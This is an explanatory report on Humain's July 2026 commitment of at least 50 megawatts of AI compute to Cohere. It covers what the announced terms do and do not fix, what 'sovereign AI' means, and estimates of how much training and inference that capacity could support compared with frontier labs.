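# Humain's commitment of at least 50 megawatts of AI compute to Cohere

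## Who are Humain and Cohere, and what is AI compute?

On 9 July 2026 Humain, a Saudi state-backed artificial intelligence company, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, announced that Humain will set aside at least 50 megawatts of AI compute for Cohere's next generation of models. Gad (2026) reports in *HUMAIN pacts with Cohere to develop AI compute, sovereign models* that the capacity should be live by the fourth quarter of 2027 and that the companies will also develop models together, some of them in Arabic. As of December 2026, Cohere therefore cannot yet use the capacity.

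### Humain

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. *Cohere lands compute and development deal with Saudi Arabia's AI firm Humain* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes Humain as the operating arm of the kingdom's AI strategy.

The PIF owns 51% of Humain, and Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, owns 49% through a subsidiary, as Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. News reports from July 2026 that call Humain a PIF company predate Aramco's purchase, which closed at the start of November 2026, almost four months after the Cohere announcement. The PIF and Aramco had signed a non-binding term sheet in October 2025 for Aramco to buy a large minority stake, according to Wamda's *PIF, Aramco join forces through HUMAIN to accelerate Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions* (2025). Aramco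 is also handing over AI, computing and digital assets. The Saudi state controls both shareholders, so Humain remains under state control.

Humain divides its work into data centres, cloud services, AI models and applications. It plans to have 3 gigawatts (3,000 megawatts) of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Cohere's 50 megawatts would be about one-sixtieth of that. The cloud business lets other organisations use Humain's computing power without owning the hardware.

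Humain's main model is ALLaM, a large language model (a model that reads and writes text) focused on Arabic. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models* credits the first version to SDAIA, the Saudi government's data and AI authority, which launched it in 2023. Humain now uses ALLaM internally, builds products on it, and installs it on its Horizon personal computers.

The applications also include Humain Chat, a chatbot, and Humain One, which Humain markets to companies as an operating system for AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to a Humain release that AAP carried, Humain One includes tools for building agents, managing a company's data and watching for security risks, and businesses worldwide will be able to get it through Amazon's cloud marketplace. Cohere sells a similar product, so Humain would be to some degree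 its rival for the same business customers, as well as its supplier of computing and its partner in building models.

Humain has many partners besides Cohere. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AWS, Qualcomm, AMD, Cisco, Microsoft, Adobe and xAI among the companies Humain partnered with in its first 16 months.

### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all former University of Toronto students, founded Cohere in 2019, and Gomez is its chief executive. The university is now a customer, and its *U of T partnership with Cohere sets the stage for responsible AI* calls Cohere the only Canadian company developing frontier models, which are models near the leading edge of ability. Cohere has headquarters in Toronto and San Francisco and offices in London, New York, Montreal, Paris and Seoul, according to its joint announcement with the Montreal research institute Mila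 (2026). Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement in September 2026, which would add a headquarters in Berlin if regulators approve the merger.

Cohere's best-known models are the Command family, which generate text. It also sells more specialised models. Embed and Rerank help search software find the right document, Transcribe turns speech into text, and others translate or extract the contents of files. North is a workplace platform built on top of the models. Employees can use it to answer questions, summarise reports, and draft tables or slideshows, and it can draw on the Gmail, Slack or Salesforce accounts that their employer already uses. North cites sources in its answers so that readers can check them.

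North stands out for where it can run. Dataconomy (2025) reports that a customer can install it on its own servers, in a private section of a commercial cloud, or in an "air-gapped" environment, which has no connection to outside networks. The smallest installation needs two GPUs, a type of specialised chip. A bank or ministry that may not send its files to an outside company can still use North, because the software can run where the files are kept.

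OpenAI offers ChatGPT to anyone with a browser, runs it on machines it owns or rents, and pays for the computing behind every message, including those from people who pay nothing. Cohere signs contracts with organisations, and a customer that installs North on its own hardware buys the chips and pays for the electricity. Cohere still has to create the model, and it also runs models on dedicated machines for customers who don't want to own them. The businesses differ mainly in emphasis, since OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to companies. Semafor's *Saudi AI champion HUMAIN to supply compute to Canada startup Cohere* (2026) names both as Cohere's competitors for enterprise sales and notes that Cohere has concentrated on government contracts.

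### What AI compute is

AI compute is the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, along with the networking, power and cooling those chips need. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen by doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. AI models also need vast numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel, and a GPU does these much faster than an ordinary processor.

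A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or users can adapt to many tasks. It consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them to what the user types. Large models have billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough GPUs can run the model.

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers questions in Arabic for an insurance company's staff. Training the model starts with random weights and a huge collection of text. The GPUs take a passage, calculate the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of one), measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Training can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and the GPUs need very fast connections because every chip has to work from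 the same updated weights.

The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use to an insurer, so the developer trains it further on far less material. The developer may show the model examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. Finally, the developer may train the model on Arabic policies and claims, which is called domain adaptation.

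The developer then fixes the weights and copies the file to the insurer's servers. An employee asks whether a policy covers flood damage. The GPUs pass the question through the weights, produce one token of the answer, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. This use of a finished model is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, so every employee can use the same file, and the model retains nothing from a conversation unless someone trains it again.

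Training a model requires far more computation than using it to answer a question, a step called inference. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. That fits into the memory of two 80-gigabyte GPUs, so a capable model can run on little hardware. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, and training takes about six. Training this model on 10 trillion tokens therefore requires about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly as many as generating 60 billion answers of 500 tokens, at about 10¹⁴ operations each.

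A developer with few users, or whose users run its models on their own machines, will use most of its computing for training and research. The developer of a popular chatbot can easily use more for inference. Published accounts of the Humain deal differ on what the computing is for. Hemmadi describes capacity to host and run Cohere's models and tools, while Middle East AI News lists model research, reinforcement learning and work on making inference more efficient.

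### Why companies book years ahead, and in megawatts

A data centre for AI needs land, a grid connection, transformers, cooling equipment and chips, and several of these have long waiting lists. An AI developer that waits until it needs the capacity may find that others have taken it. The data centre's owner also benefits from signing early, because a committed customer makes it easier to borrow money for construction. Long contracts suit both. Cohere's five-year contract with the cloud company Boost Run, for example, is worth $525.6 million (Compute Forecast, *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*, 2026), or about $105 million a year.

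In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Humain, Cohere Launch Strategic Partnership to Expand AI Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia*, Gomez says that new generations of models require sustained access to high-performance computing. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, goes further and calls access to computing capacity the defining factor in the future of AI. Amin sells that capacity, so his claim calls for some caution, but developers' willingness to sign multi-year contracts is some evidence for it. Hemmadi observes that a developer's growing demand for compute usually reflects either current use of its tools or use that it projects. Developers that rely on projections risk overestimating how many customers they will have.

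The megawatt, a unit of electrical power, became the usual measure of AI compute because a site's power capacity changes less often than its chips. The grid connection and cooling system limit how much electricity the machines can draw, and that limit may last for decades. Chips change every year or two, and a company signing in 2026 for delivery in late 2027 may not have decided which ones to install. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes Humain's recent plan with Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs, as up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs. One generation of chips is due to arrive from late 2026 and a newer one in 2027.

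Megawatts are only a rough measure of computing, though. One 50-megawatt site can perform several times as many calculations as another, depending on the age of their chips and how much of the power goes to cooling. Companies also do not always make clear whether a figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole building.

### What "sovereign AI" means

Both companies often use the word "sovereign", which has no settled meaning. Fortune (2026) describes a group of "middle powers", including Canada, that want alternatives to American and Chinese technology, and lists the common elements of their efforts: local companies building powerful models, local infrastructure, control of data, and a fit with national priorities. A country can have some of these without the others, so it is more useful to ask where the machines are, whose law applies, who owns the model and who can switch it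 off.

Location is the easiest of these to establish and the one Humain can most clearly provide. If a Saudi ministry runs its AI in a data centre in the kingdom, the machines are in the country, and usually the data is too.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data that it controls, even when the data is stored abroad. Because Cohere has a headquarters in San Francisco, the act probably applies to any data it hosts itself. Data that a customer keeps on its own disconnected servers is much harder to obtain through Cohere, which is a large part of why customers want private installation.

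When Canadian ministers talk about "sovereign AI", they tend to mean domestic ownership of the model. In August 2025, Canada signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to explore uses of AI in the public service. The procurement minister, Joël Lightbound, tied sovereign AI to digital sovereignty and to buying from home-grown companies (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). By that standard, a Cohere model is sovereign only for Canada. Cohere uses the term more loosely in its marketing, which presents its merger with Aleph Alpha as the first "transatlantic sovereign AI solution". That phrase makes little sense if sovereignty means ownership by one nation, but more if it means that each customer controls its own installation.

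Humain uses the word in close to that second sense with another partner, the French developer Mistral. Their joint announcement refers to "operational sovereignty" and to open models that organisations can customise and run on their own terms. Sovereignty in this sense depends on whether someone else can cut off access. An insurer that holds the weights on its own air-gapped servers can keep using the model even if the developer goes bankrupt or falls out with its government, although it will get no further updates. An insurer that reaches the same model over the internet loses it when the developer closes the account. A developer that trains its models in somebody else's data centre depends in turn on the centre's owner and on the United States, whose export licences govern the supply of the most advanced chips.

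## What did the two companies agree in July 2026?

According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Canada's Gulf investment ties deepen with Humain AI collaboration*, Humain and Cohere announced the deal in a joint statement while the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was visiting Saudi Arabia. If the companies have also signed a detailed contract, they have not published it. The available sources are a few paragraphs from the press release, which Gad gives most fully, and summaries in other outlets. Under the announced terms, Humain sets aside computing capacity for Cohere, the companies develop models together, and they encourage businesses in the region to adopt AI. Several reporters replaced the announcement's mild verbs with stronger ones.

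### The 50 megawatts

In the text that Gad gives, Humain "will designate at least 50 MW of dedicated AI compute capacity" for Cohere's next foundation models. Designating capacity means reserving it, which a supplier can do before the capacity is built and without agreeing to compensate the customer if it is late. A delivery obligation requires the supplier to hand over working machines by a set date, and the supplier usually owes the customer something if it fails.

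"Designate" seems to be the companies' own word. It also appears in a release from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada and in Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. Hemmadi writes that Humain is "committing" the capacity, and Semafor reports that Humain is supplying it. The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere to build AI data center* (2026) describes a partnership to build a computing centre, which would make Cohere a co-developer of the site. Gad's fuller text doesn't mention Cohere putting money or staff into construction, so it is more likely that Humain will build the centre for Cohere to use.

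"Dedicated" machines serve only one customer, so Cohere would not have to compete with Humain's other clients for GPUs. Customers of an ordinary cloud service share a pool of machines and may have to wait at busy times.

Humain will earmark a minimum of 50 megawatts for Cohere. That figure does not set a minimum for how much Cohere uses or pays for, and the companies have not announced any purchase commitment by Cohere. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says that Cohere "selected" Humain for its first significant compute deployment outside North America, which does not necessarily mean that Cohere has ordered a fixed quantity.

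Middle East AI News reports that the companies also call the project one of the region's largest dedicated AI deployments. The word "dedicated" limits the comparison to capacity that an owner reserves for particular customers. Fifty megawatts is a small part of what Humain plans to build.

### The date and the room to grow

The companies expect the capacity to be live by the fourth quarter of 2027, which is a forecast rather than a promise. Asharq Al-Awsat describes the capacity as scheduled for then, which sounds more definite, while The Circuit calls the date a target. "By the fourth quarter" could mean by the start of October or by the end of December.

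It is not clear that all 50 megawatts are due by late 2027. In Gad's text, the date applies to "a significant expansion of AI compute capacity", and the 50-megawatt figure is in a separate sentence with no date. Humain could switch on part of the capacity in late 2027 and the rest in 2028, and still have done what it announced. Semafor's summary, in which the supply starts in late 2027, fits that reading. Owners often open large data centres in stages, but doing so here would affect Cohere's plans. A training run designed for the full 50 megawatts would take about five times as long on 10.

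The companies add that they will have "the ability to scale the deployment over the next five years" as demand for compute increases, but they do not explain whose demand counts or who decides whether to expand. Cohere might hold an option to require more capacity at an agreed price, which would be valuable while chips are scarce. Humain might only have to offer spare capacity to Cohere first. Or the site might have space for more machines, with everything else left for later negotiation. Fast Company Middle East's *Humain and Cohere partner to build one of the Middle East’s largest* describes the additional capacity as something the companies expect to add. Asharq Al-Awsat writes that the capacity "may be expanded", which is closer to the wording in Gad.

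The five years are the period in which the deployment may grow, not the length of a contract. Counted from the announcement, that period ends in July 2031, about three and a half years after the machines are due to start running.

### What Cohere would use the capacity for

Hemmadi reports that the capacity will host and run Cohere's models and tools. Middle East AI News instead lists model research, reinforcement learning and inference optimisation as its uses, which implies a different sort of facility.

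If Hemmadi is right, Cohere would mostly use Humain's machines to answer its customers' requests. Use would rise and fall with the working day, and an outage would stop those customers' work, so Cohere would want strong guarantees of reliability. Customers' questions and documents would pass through a Saudi data centre, which a Saudi bank might welcome but a Canadian ministry probably would not. How much capacity Cohere needed would depend on how many customers it won in and around the Gulf, and it might not need all 50 megawatts for years.

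If Middle East AI News is right, most of the work would be Cohere's own research. Inference optimisation, which means making models cheaper to run, needs no customers. Distance from users would hardly matter, and interruptions would do less harm, because developers save copies of a model's weights during training and can resume from the latest one. Large training runs, however, would need GPUs close together with very fast connections, so Humain could not easily split the 50 megawatts across several sites. Cohere could use the capacity heavily from the first day, whether or not it had customers in the region, but it would have to keep unreleased models in a building it did not control.

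The evidence suggests that the compute is probably for research. The joint statement ties the capacity to "next-generation foundation models", and Amin says the deal reflects Humain's ability to support "model research and development". Middle East AI News cites the two companies as its source and lists specific uses, whereas Hemmadi's item is a short briefing that may have simplified the point.

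Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, is less specific. He says that Humain's infrastructure gives Cohere the "scale and flexibility" that future enterprise models will need, and that it supports the company's long-term compute requirements. Cohere may well intend to use it for both training models and serving customers, since it can switch many of the same GPUs between the two. It would then need the fast connections that training requires and the reliability that customers expect.

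### Joint models and business customers

The companies will also "collaborate to develop" Arabic-language foundation models, models adapted to particular domains, and special-purpose models for individual businesses or industries. They do not give a number of models, a size, a budget or a release date, so the wording could cover a modest research project or the start of something much larger. Gomez says the work will benefit "Saudi Arabia and beyond", which suggests that Cohere hopes to offer some of the results outside the kingdom.

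It is unclear whether this joint work would use the same 50 megawatts. Gad writes that the capacity supports Cohere's own next-generation models, and mentions the joint models separately. Middle East AI News describes the agreement to build joint models as backed by that capacity. If so, Cohere could not use the GPUs for the next version of Command while they were training a joint Arabic model.

For business customers, the companies will "join efforts to advance enterprise AI adoption across the region". Cohere would contribute its experience with secure AI for organisations, and Humain its "full-stack" business, which runs from data centres to finished applications. The aims include higher productivity and better knowledge management and customer engagement, which are general enough to apply to almost any office software. Asharq Al-Awsat describes adoption across Saudi Arabia rather than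 the wider region.

This falls short of a joint sales agreement. Neither company has said that it will sell the other's products, share revenue with it or refer customers to it. They also have not said that they will keep Humain One and Cohere's North from competing.

### What a capacity contract normally fixes

A contract to reserve computing capacity normally also sets a price, often per GPU per hour or per kilowatt per month, and a term in years. The customer usually has to pay for everything it reserves, so a developer that reserves 1,000 GPUs and needs only 600 still pays for 1,000.

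The contract also sets service levels. A supplier might guarantee that the machines will be available 99% of the time, which allows about seven hours of downtime a month, and give the customer a credit if availability falls below that. For a site not yet built, the parties also agree what happens if it opens late. The supplier may owe a fixed sum for each day of delay, and the customer may be able to end the contract after some months.

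The terms that Humain and Cohere have made public do not entitle Cohere to any money if no machines are running in January 2028, or Humain to any if the machines are ready and Cohere no longer wants them. Terms for such payments may still exist, since companies often keep prices and penalties confidential even in binding contracts.

Humain and Cohere's deal has no public financial figure, although other deals by each company do. Cohere's contract with Boost Run has a public value and a public term of five years, Compute Forecast reports. Humain's August 2026 agreement with Mistral has weaker wording on data centres, which Mistral "will explore using", than Cohere's deal has on capacity. But Humain and Mistral put the scale of their collaboration in the hundreds of millions of euros.

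### What the companies have not disclosed

The published accounts leave these terms open:

- The price is unknown, and Hemmadi reports that the companies did not disclose any financial terms. Cohere might pay entirely in cash, or Humain might charge less in return for help with Arabic models.
- Amin places the deployment in Saudi Arabia, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, but the companies have not named a city or a data centre. Without a site, outsiders cannot check whether construction has begun or whether a grid connection exists.
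- The companies have not named a type of chip or its manufacturer. Humain works with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, so the answer is not obvious.
- They have not given a contract length. The five years apply only to expansion.
- Neither company has claimed exclusivity. Humain made its agreement with Mistral less than seven weeks later, so it evidently remains free to work with other model developers.
- The companies have not explained who would own the joint models. Each will contribute its own intellectual property, as Middle East AI News reports, which makes ownership harder to settle by assumption.
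- They have not announced that Humain will take shares in Cohere, or Cohere in Humain.

In October 2026 Cohere completed the first part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) names Prosperity7 Ventures among the investors, but not Humain or the PIF. Prosperity7 is a fund that belongs to Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm and had already invested in Cohere. Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain, so it now has a financial interest in both sides of the deal, but there is no sign that the July agreement created this link.

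The public terms do not cover what happens if one company merges or changes owner, such as whether the other may withdraw. A full contract usually does. Aramco has become a large shareholder in Humain since July, and Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha still needs regulators' approval.

### How the Canadian government classed the deal

Prime Minister Carney's release on the results of his visit lists the Humain deal separately from 13 new commercial agreements and memorandums of understanding (MOUs). Canada valued those 13 at more than C$1 billion in total. An MOU is a statement of intent that is usually not binding. The Humain deal appears further down, under "progress" on two additional commercial partnerships.

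The other partnership there is between BlackBerry, the Canadian software company, and Aramco Digital, a technology subsidiary of Saudi Aramco. They had only "commenced discussions to explore opportunities". The Humain deal was further along, because it specified an amount of compute and both companies had announced it. Still, the release describes the 13 as signed and the Humain deal as announced.

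The deal's absence from the 13 does not show that it is weaker than an MOU. The government may have left it out because it had no published value to add to the total, or because the companies did not sign anything at the ceremony in Jeddah. The omission does mean that the C$1 billion can't be used to estimate the deal's price. The release repeats only the 50 megawatts and the plan to develop models, omitting the late 2027 date and the possible expansion.

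The companies themselves connected the deal with diplomacy. A summary in Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East* describes it as "backed by diplomatic and economic alignment" between the two countries. That phrase is not a government guarantee, and the Canadian release contains no offer of public money or of help if the project runs late.

### Developments since July

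As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a site, the start of construction, a chip supplier for Cohere's capacity or any change to the terms.

In October, Humain announced a plan with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer is probably not Cohere, even though the figure matches its deal, because Cohere is Canadian and Humain had already named it publicly in July. If the customer is another company, no more than 34 megawatts of the plan could be for Cohere, and Humain would have to find at least 16 megawatts elsewhere.

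Dina reports that Cohere also committed, as part of its October funding round, to put about $1.2 billion into computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. The Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in that round. Humain's offer is unchanged, but Cohere will have another place to run its models and may have less need to expand in Saudi Arabia beyond the first 50 megawatts.

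## How much computing can 50 megawatts supply?

Fifty megawatts can run roughly 16,000 recent Nvidia GPUs. If Cohere used them only for training, they could do as much computation in about three months as Anthropic needed to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Both estimates depend on details that Humain and Cohere have not published, and the training estimate could easily be several times higher.

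### Power for the chips and power for the building

A data centre's "IT power" is the power its computing equipment uses, meaning the GPUs, the ordinary processors that feed them, and the network switches. The building also uses power for pumps, fans and chillers, and loses some in its transformers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total power divided by its IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, a building uses another 40 watts for every 100 watts of IT power.

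*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners. The higher figure seems safer for Humain, partly because of the Saudi climate. Nvidia's newest chips can be cooled with 45°C water, so some sites don't need chillers, but summer air in parts of Saudi Arabia gets about that hot.

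The companies have not said whether "50 MW" means IT power, which is the power the computing equipment draws, or power for the whole building. The building would draw 60 to 70 megawatts if the figure means IT power, but only 36 to 42 megawatts would reach the computing equipment if it covers the whole building. "AI compute capacity" sounds more like IT power, and Humain's lenders also seem to count that way. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes a November loan to Humain that pays for GPUs drawing about 25 megawatts of "IT load".

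### From megawatts to GPUs

Humain's October plan with Nvidia calls for 84 megawatts for about 27,000 GPUs, or 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. A single GPU draws much less. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from a chip research firm, puts one model from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation at 1.4 kilowatts for the chip alone and 2.12 kilowatts with its share of processors, networking and cooling.

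The 3.1 kilowatts figure averages two GPU generations. EconoTimes splits the plan into 14 megawatts for about 6,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs (2.3 kilowatts each) and 70 megawatts for about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin GPUs (3.3 kilowatts each). The table applies these ratios to Cohere's capacity and assumes that Humain's 84 megawatts is IT power.

| Meaning of "50 MW" | IT power | GPUs at Humain's average | If all Blackwell Ultra | If all Vera Rubin |
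|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power only | 50 MW | 16,100 | 21,400 | 15,000 |
| Whole building, PUE 1.2 | 41.7 MW | 13,400 | 17,900 | 12,500 |
| Whole building, PUE 1.4 | 35.7 MW | 11,500 | 15,300 | 10,700 |

The top row still applies if Humain's 84 megawatts and its 50 megawatts for Cohere both cover whole buildings, because both numbers then include the overhead. Humain probably counts megawatts the same way in both announcements, so 16,000 is a reasonable central estimate.

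Nvidia's more optimistic figure is that 100 megawatts can power 40,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, which would mean 20,000 for Cohere's 50 megawatts. That figure assumes a large site built around Nvidia's data centre design. Chips from AMD or Qualcomm would need a separate calculation.

### From GPUs to a training run

The computation available for a training run is the number of GPUs, times each GPU's peak operations per second, times the share of that peak achieved in practice (utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds.

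Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at 360 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. That rating assumes the model contains zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip half the multiplications, but developers almost never train models that way. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) says that nobody used the feature when Nvidia introduced it for model weights. The realistic peak is therefore half the rating, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU.

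GPUs fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory, for results from other GPUs, and for engineers to replace broken parts. A utilisation of 35% is a plausible assumption for a large run, but nobody can measure it for a site that does not exist. With 16,000 GPUs and a run of 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the calculation is:

16,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations

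By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that is enough to train a model with 300 billion weights on 60 trillion tokens. The same GPUs could train the earlier example's 100-billion-weight model in about five days.

The estimate is a little cautious, since 50 megawatts would power about 21,400 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at Humain's ratio. But by late 2027, Humain is more likely to be installing Vera Rubin chips. The next table keeps the 35% utilisation and 90 days but changes the chip and number format.

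| GPUs | Number format | Peak operations per second, per GPU | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,400 Blackwell Ultra | 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 21,400 Blackwell Ultra | 8-bit | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 15,000 Vera Rubin | 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 15,000 Vera Rubin | 8-bit | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 15,000 Vera Rubin | 4-bit | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

The number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each value it multiplies, matters most. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less precise, and rounding errors can spoil a training run if engineers do not control them. With the same 50 megawatts, the newer generation does only about 12% more work than the older one in 16-bit arithmetic, but about two and a half times as much in 8-bit. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia doubled the width of Vera Rubin's main arithmetic units only for the 8-bit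 and 4-bit formats because it expects most AI work to move to them.

The larger totals are less certain than the 16-bit ones. Faster arithmetic does not speed up the network between GPUs, so utilisation would probably fall, and developers usually keep parts of a model in 16-bit form. If utilisation fell to 20%, the 8-bit run on Vera Rubin would total about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, still more than double the 16-bit figure. The other uncertainties are smaller. Interpreting "50 MW" differently lowers the total by at most 29%, and moving utilisation to 30% or 40% changes it by about a seventh.

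### How that compares with frontier models

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives data on how Anthropic's models have improved and responds to OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's report on it, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

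On the cautious assumptions above, Cohere could match that in a single 90-day run. The comparison probably understates Cohere's position. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that the company's next very large model will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for its first stage of training alone. Cohere's 50 megawatts of Vera Rubin hardware would take more than two years to do that in 16-bit arithmetic, or about six months in 8-bit at the same utilisation. Nesov is guessing from outside Anthropic, and had just halved an earlier estimate for another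 Claude model because of the company's disclosure.

Estimates of the computing used to train other developers' models vary widely. *Power & grid demand*, a data page that reproduces Epoch AI's figures, lists about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, 4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a later and more capable OpenAI model. A developer evidently does not need a record-breaking training run to build a leading model.

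Fifty megawatts is therefore enough to train a model of the size that leading companies released in 2026, but using as much computation would not guarantee the same quality. Kaplan attributes Anthropic's efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms, and Cohere may need more operations to reach the same ability if its methods are less efficient. Cohere's first models from the site would also have to compete with newer models, since they would probably appear in 2028.

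### Experiments, reinforcement learning and serving

A developer's final training run is only part of the computing it uses. Before starting one, researchers train many small models to compare mixtures of data, model designs and training settings. Some of these experiments fail, and a large run may also fail and have to restart from a saved copy. The published total for a finished model normally leaves all of this out.

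Reinforcement learning can also take a large share of the computing. The model attempts each task many times, which requires inference, and tasks with many steps need a great deal of it. The results can justify this use of computing. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Anthropic did not test them all under the same conditions, so the gaps are approximate, but they suggest that later training made much of the difference.

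A developer that hosts its own models also needs GPUs to serve customers for as long as they use those models, and at busy times it cannot lend those GPUs to researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the division of compute between uses as one of three things the public should be able to track.

If Cohere gave half of the Humain capacity to serving customers, a quarter to experiments and a quarter to final training, the 90-day run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would take a year. Cohere also rents compute elsewhere and could move some of this work there.

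### How many tokens could it serve?

The best public figures for Vera Rubin come from a test that Ibarra and colleagues analyse. In it, CoreWeave, an American cloud company, ran DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion weights, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. With each user receiving 300 tokens a second, the system produced 96,446 output tokens a second per megawatt, counting the building's power as well as the chips'.

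Fifty megawatts at that rate would produce about 4.8 million tokens a second, or roughly 420 billion a day. If each office worker asks 50 questions a day and gets 1,000-token answers, the cluster could serve about 2.8 million workers during an eight-hour day. The test used an early sample of the hardware, and Ibarra and colleagues have not checked CoreWeave's results. Output might well rise as engineers improve the software.

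The total depends heavily on the speed each user gets. A GPU has to read weights from memory each time it produces a token, but one reading can serve many users at once. Serving more users together makes each of them wait longer for the next token. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Three hundred tokens a second is far faster than anyone reads, so Cohere could slow the answers down and serve many more people.

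The choice of chip matters more here than it did for 16-bit training. Ibarra and colleagues find that Vera Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user. At 300 tokens a second per user, which is close to Blackwell Ultra's limit, Vera Rubin produces 5.4 times as many per megawatt.

Cohere would need a very large customer base to use 50 megawatts on ordinary office questions, especially since many of its customers run its models on their own machines. This is another reason to think the capacity is mostly for research. AI agents could raise demand, because they read files, call other software and check their work before replying. Nvidia, which benefits from high expectations of demand, says agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. At that rate, the same cluster would serve only about 190,000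 workers.

### Electricity and the largest AI sites

Running at 50 megawatts continuously for a year would use 438 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. If the 50 megawatts covers only computing equipment, cooling and other overheads would raise the total to between 526 and 613 GWh. A 90-day training run at 50 megawatts would use about 108 GWh before those overheads. Actual use would be lower, since GPUs draw less power while they wait for work.

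A 50-megawatt site is small by the standards of the biggest AI companies. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the IT power available at the three largest AI data centres it tracks, as of November 2026.

| Site | IT power | Multiple of 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 21 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 19 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 16 |

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size is far too small to close the gap. Its database mostly covers sites planned for at least about 100 megawatts, although Epoch AI accepts smaller ones outside the United States.

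The gap will probably widen before Cohere's capacity is ready. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, about 45 times Cohere's minimum. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest site, measured by computing rather than power, has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Epoch AI measures that record in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia GPU that does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Cohere's capacity would equal about 40,000 H100s if it used 16,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or about 60,000 if it used 15,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. Colossus 1, the record holder in September 2024, had 100,000 H100s.

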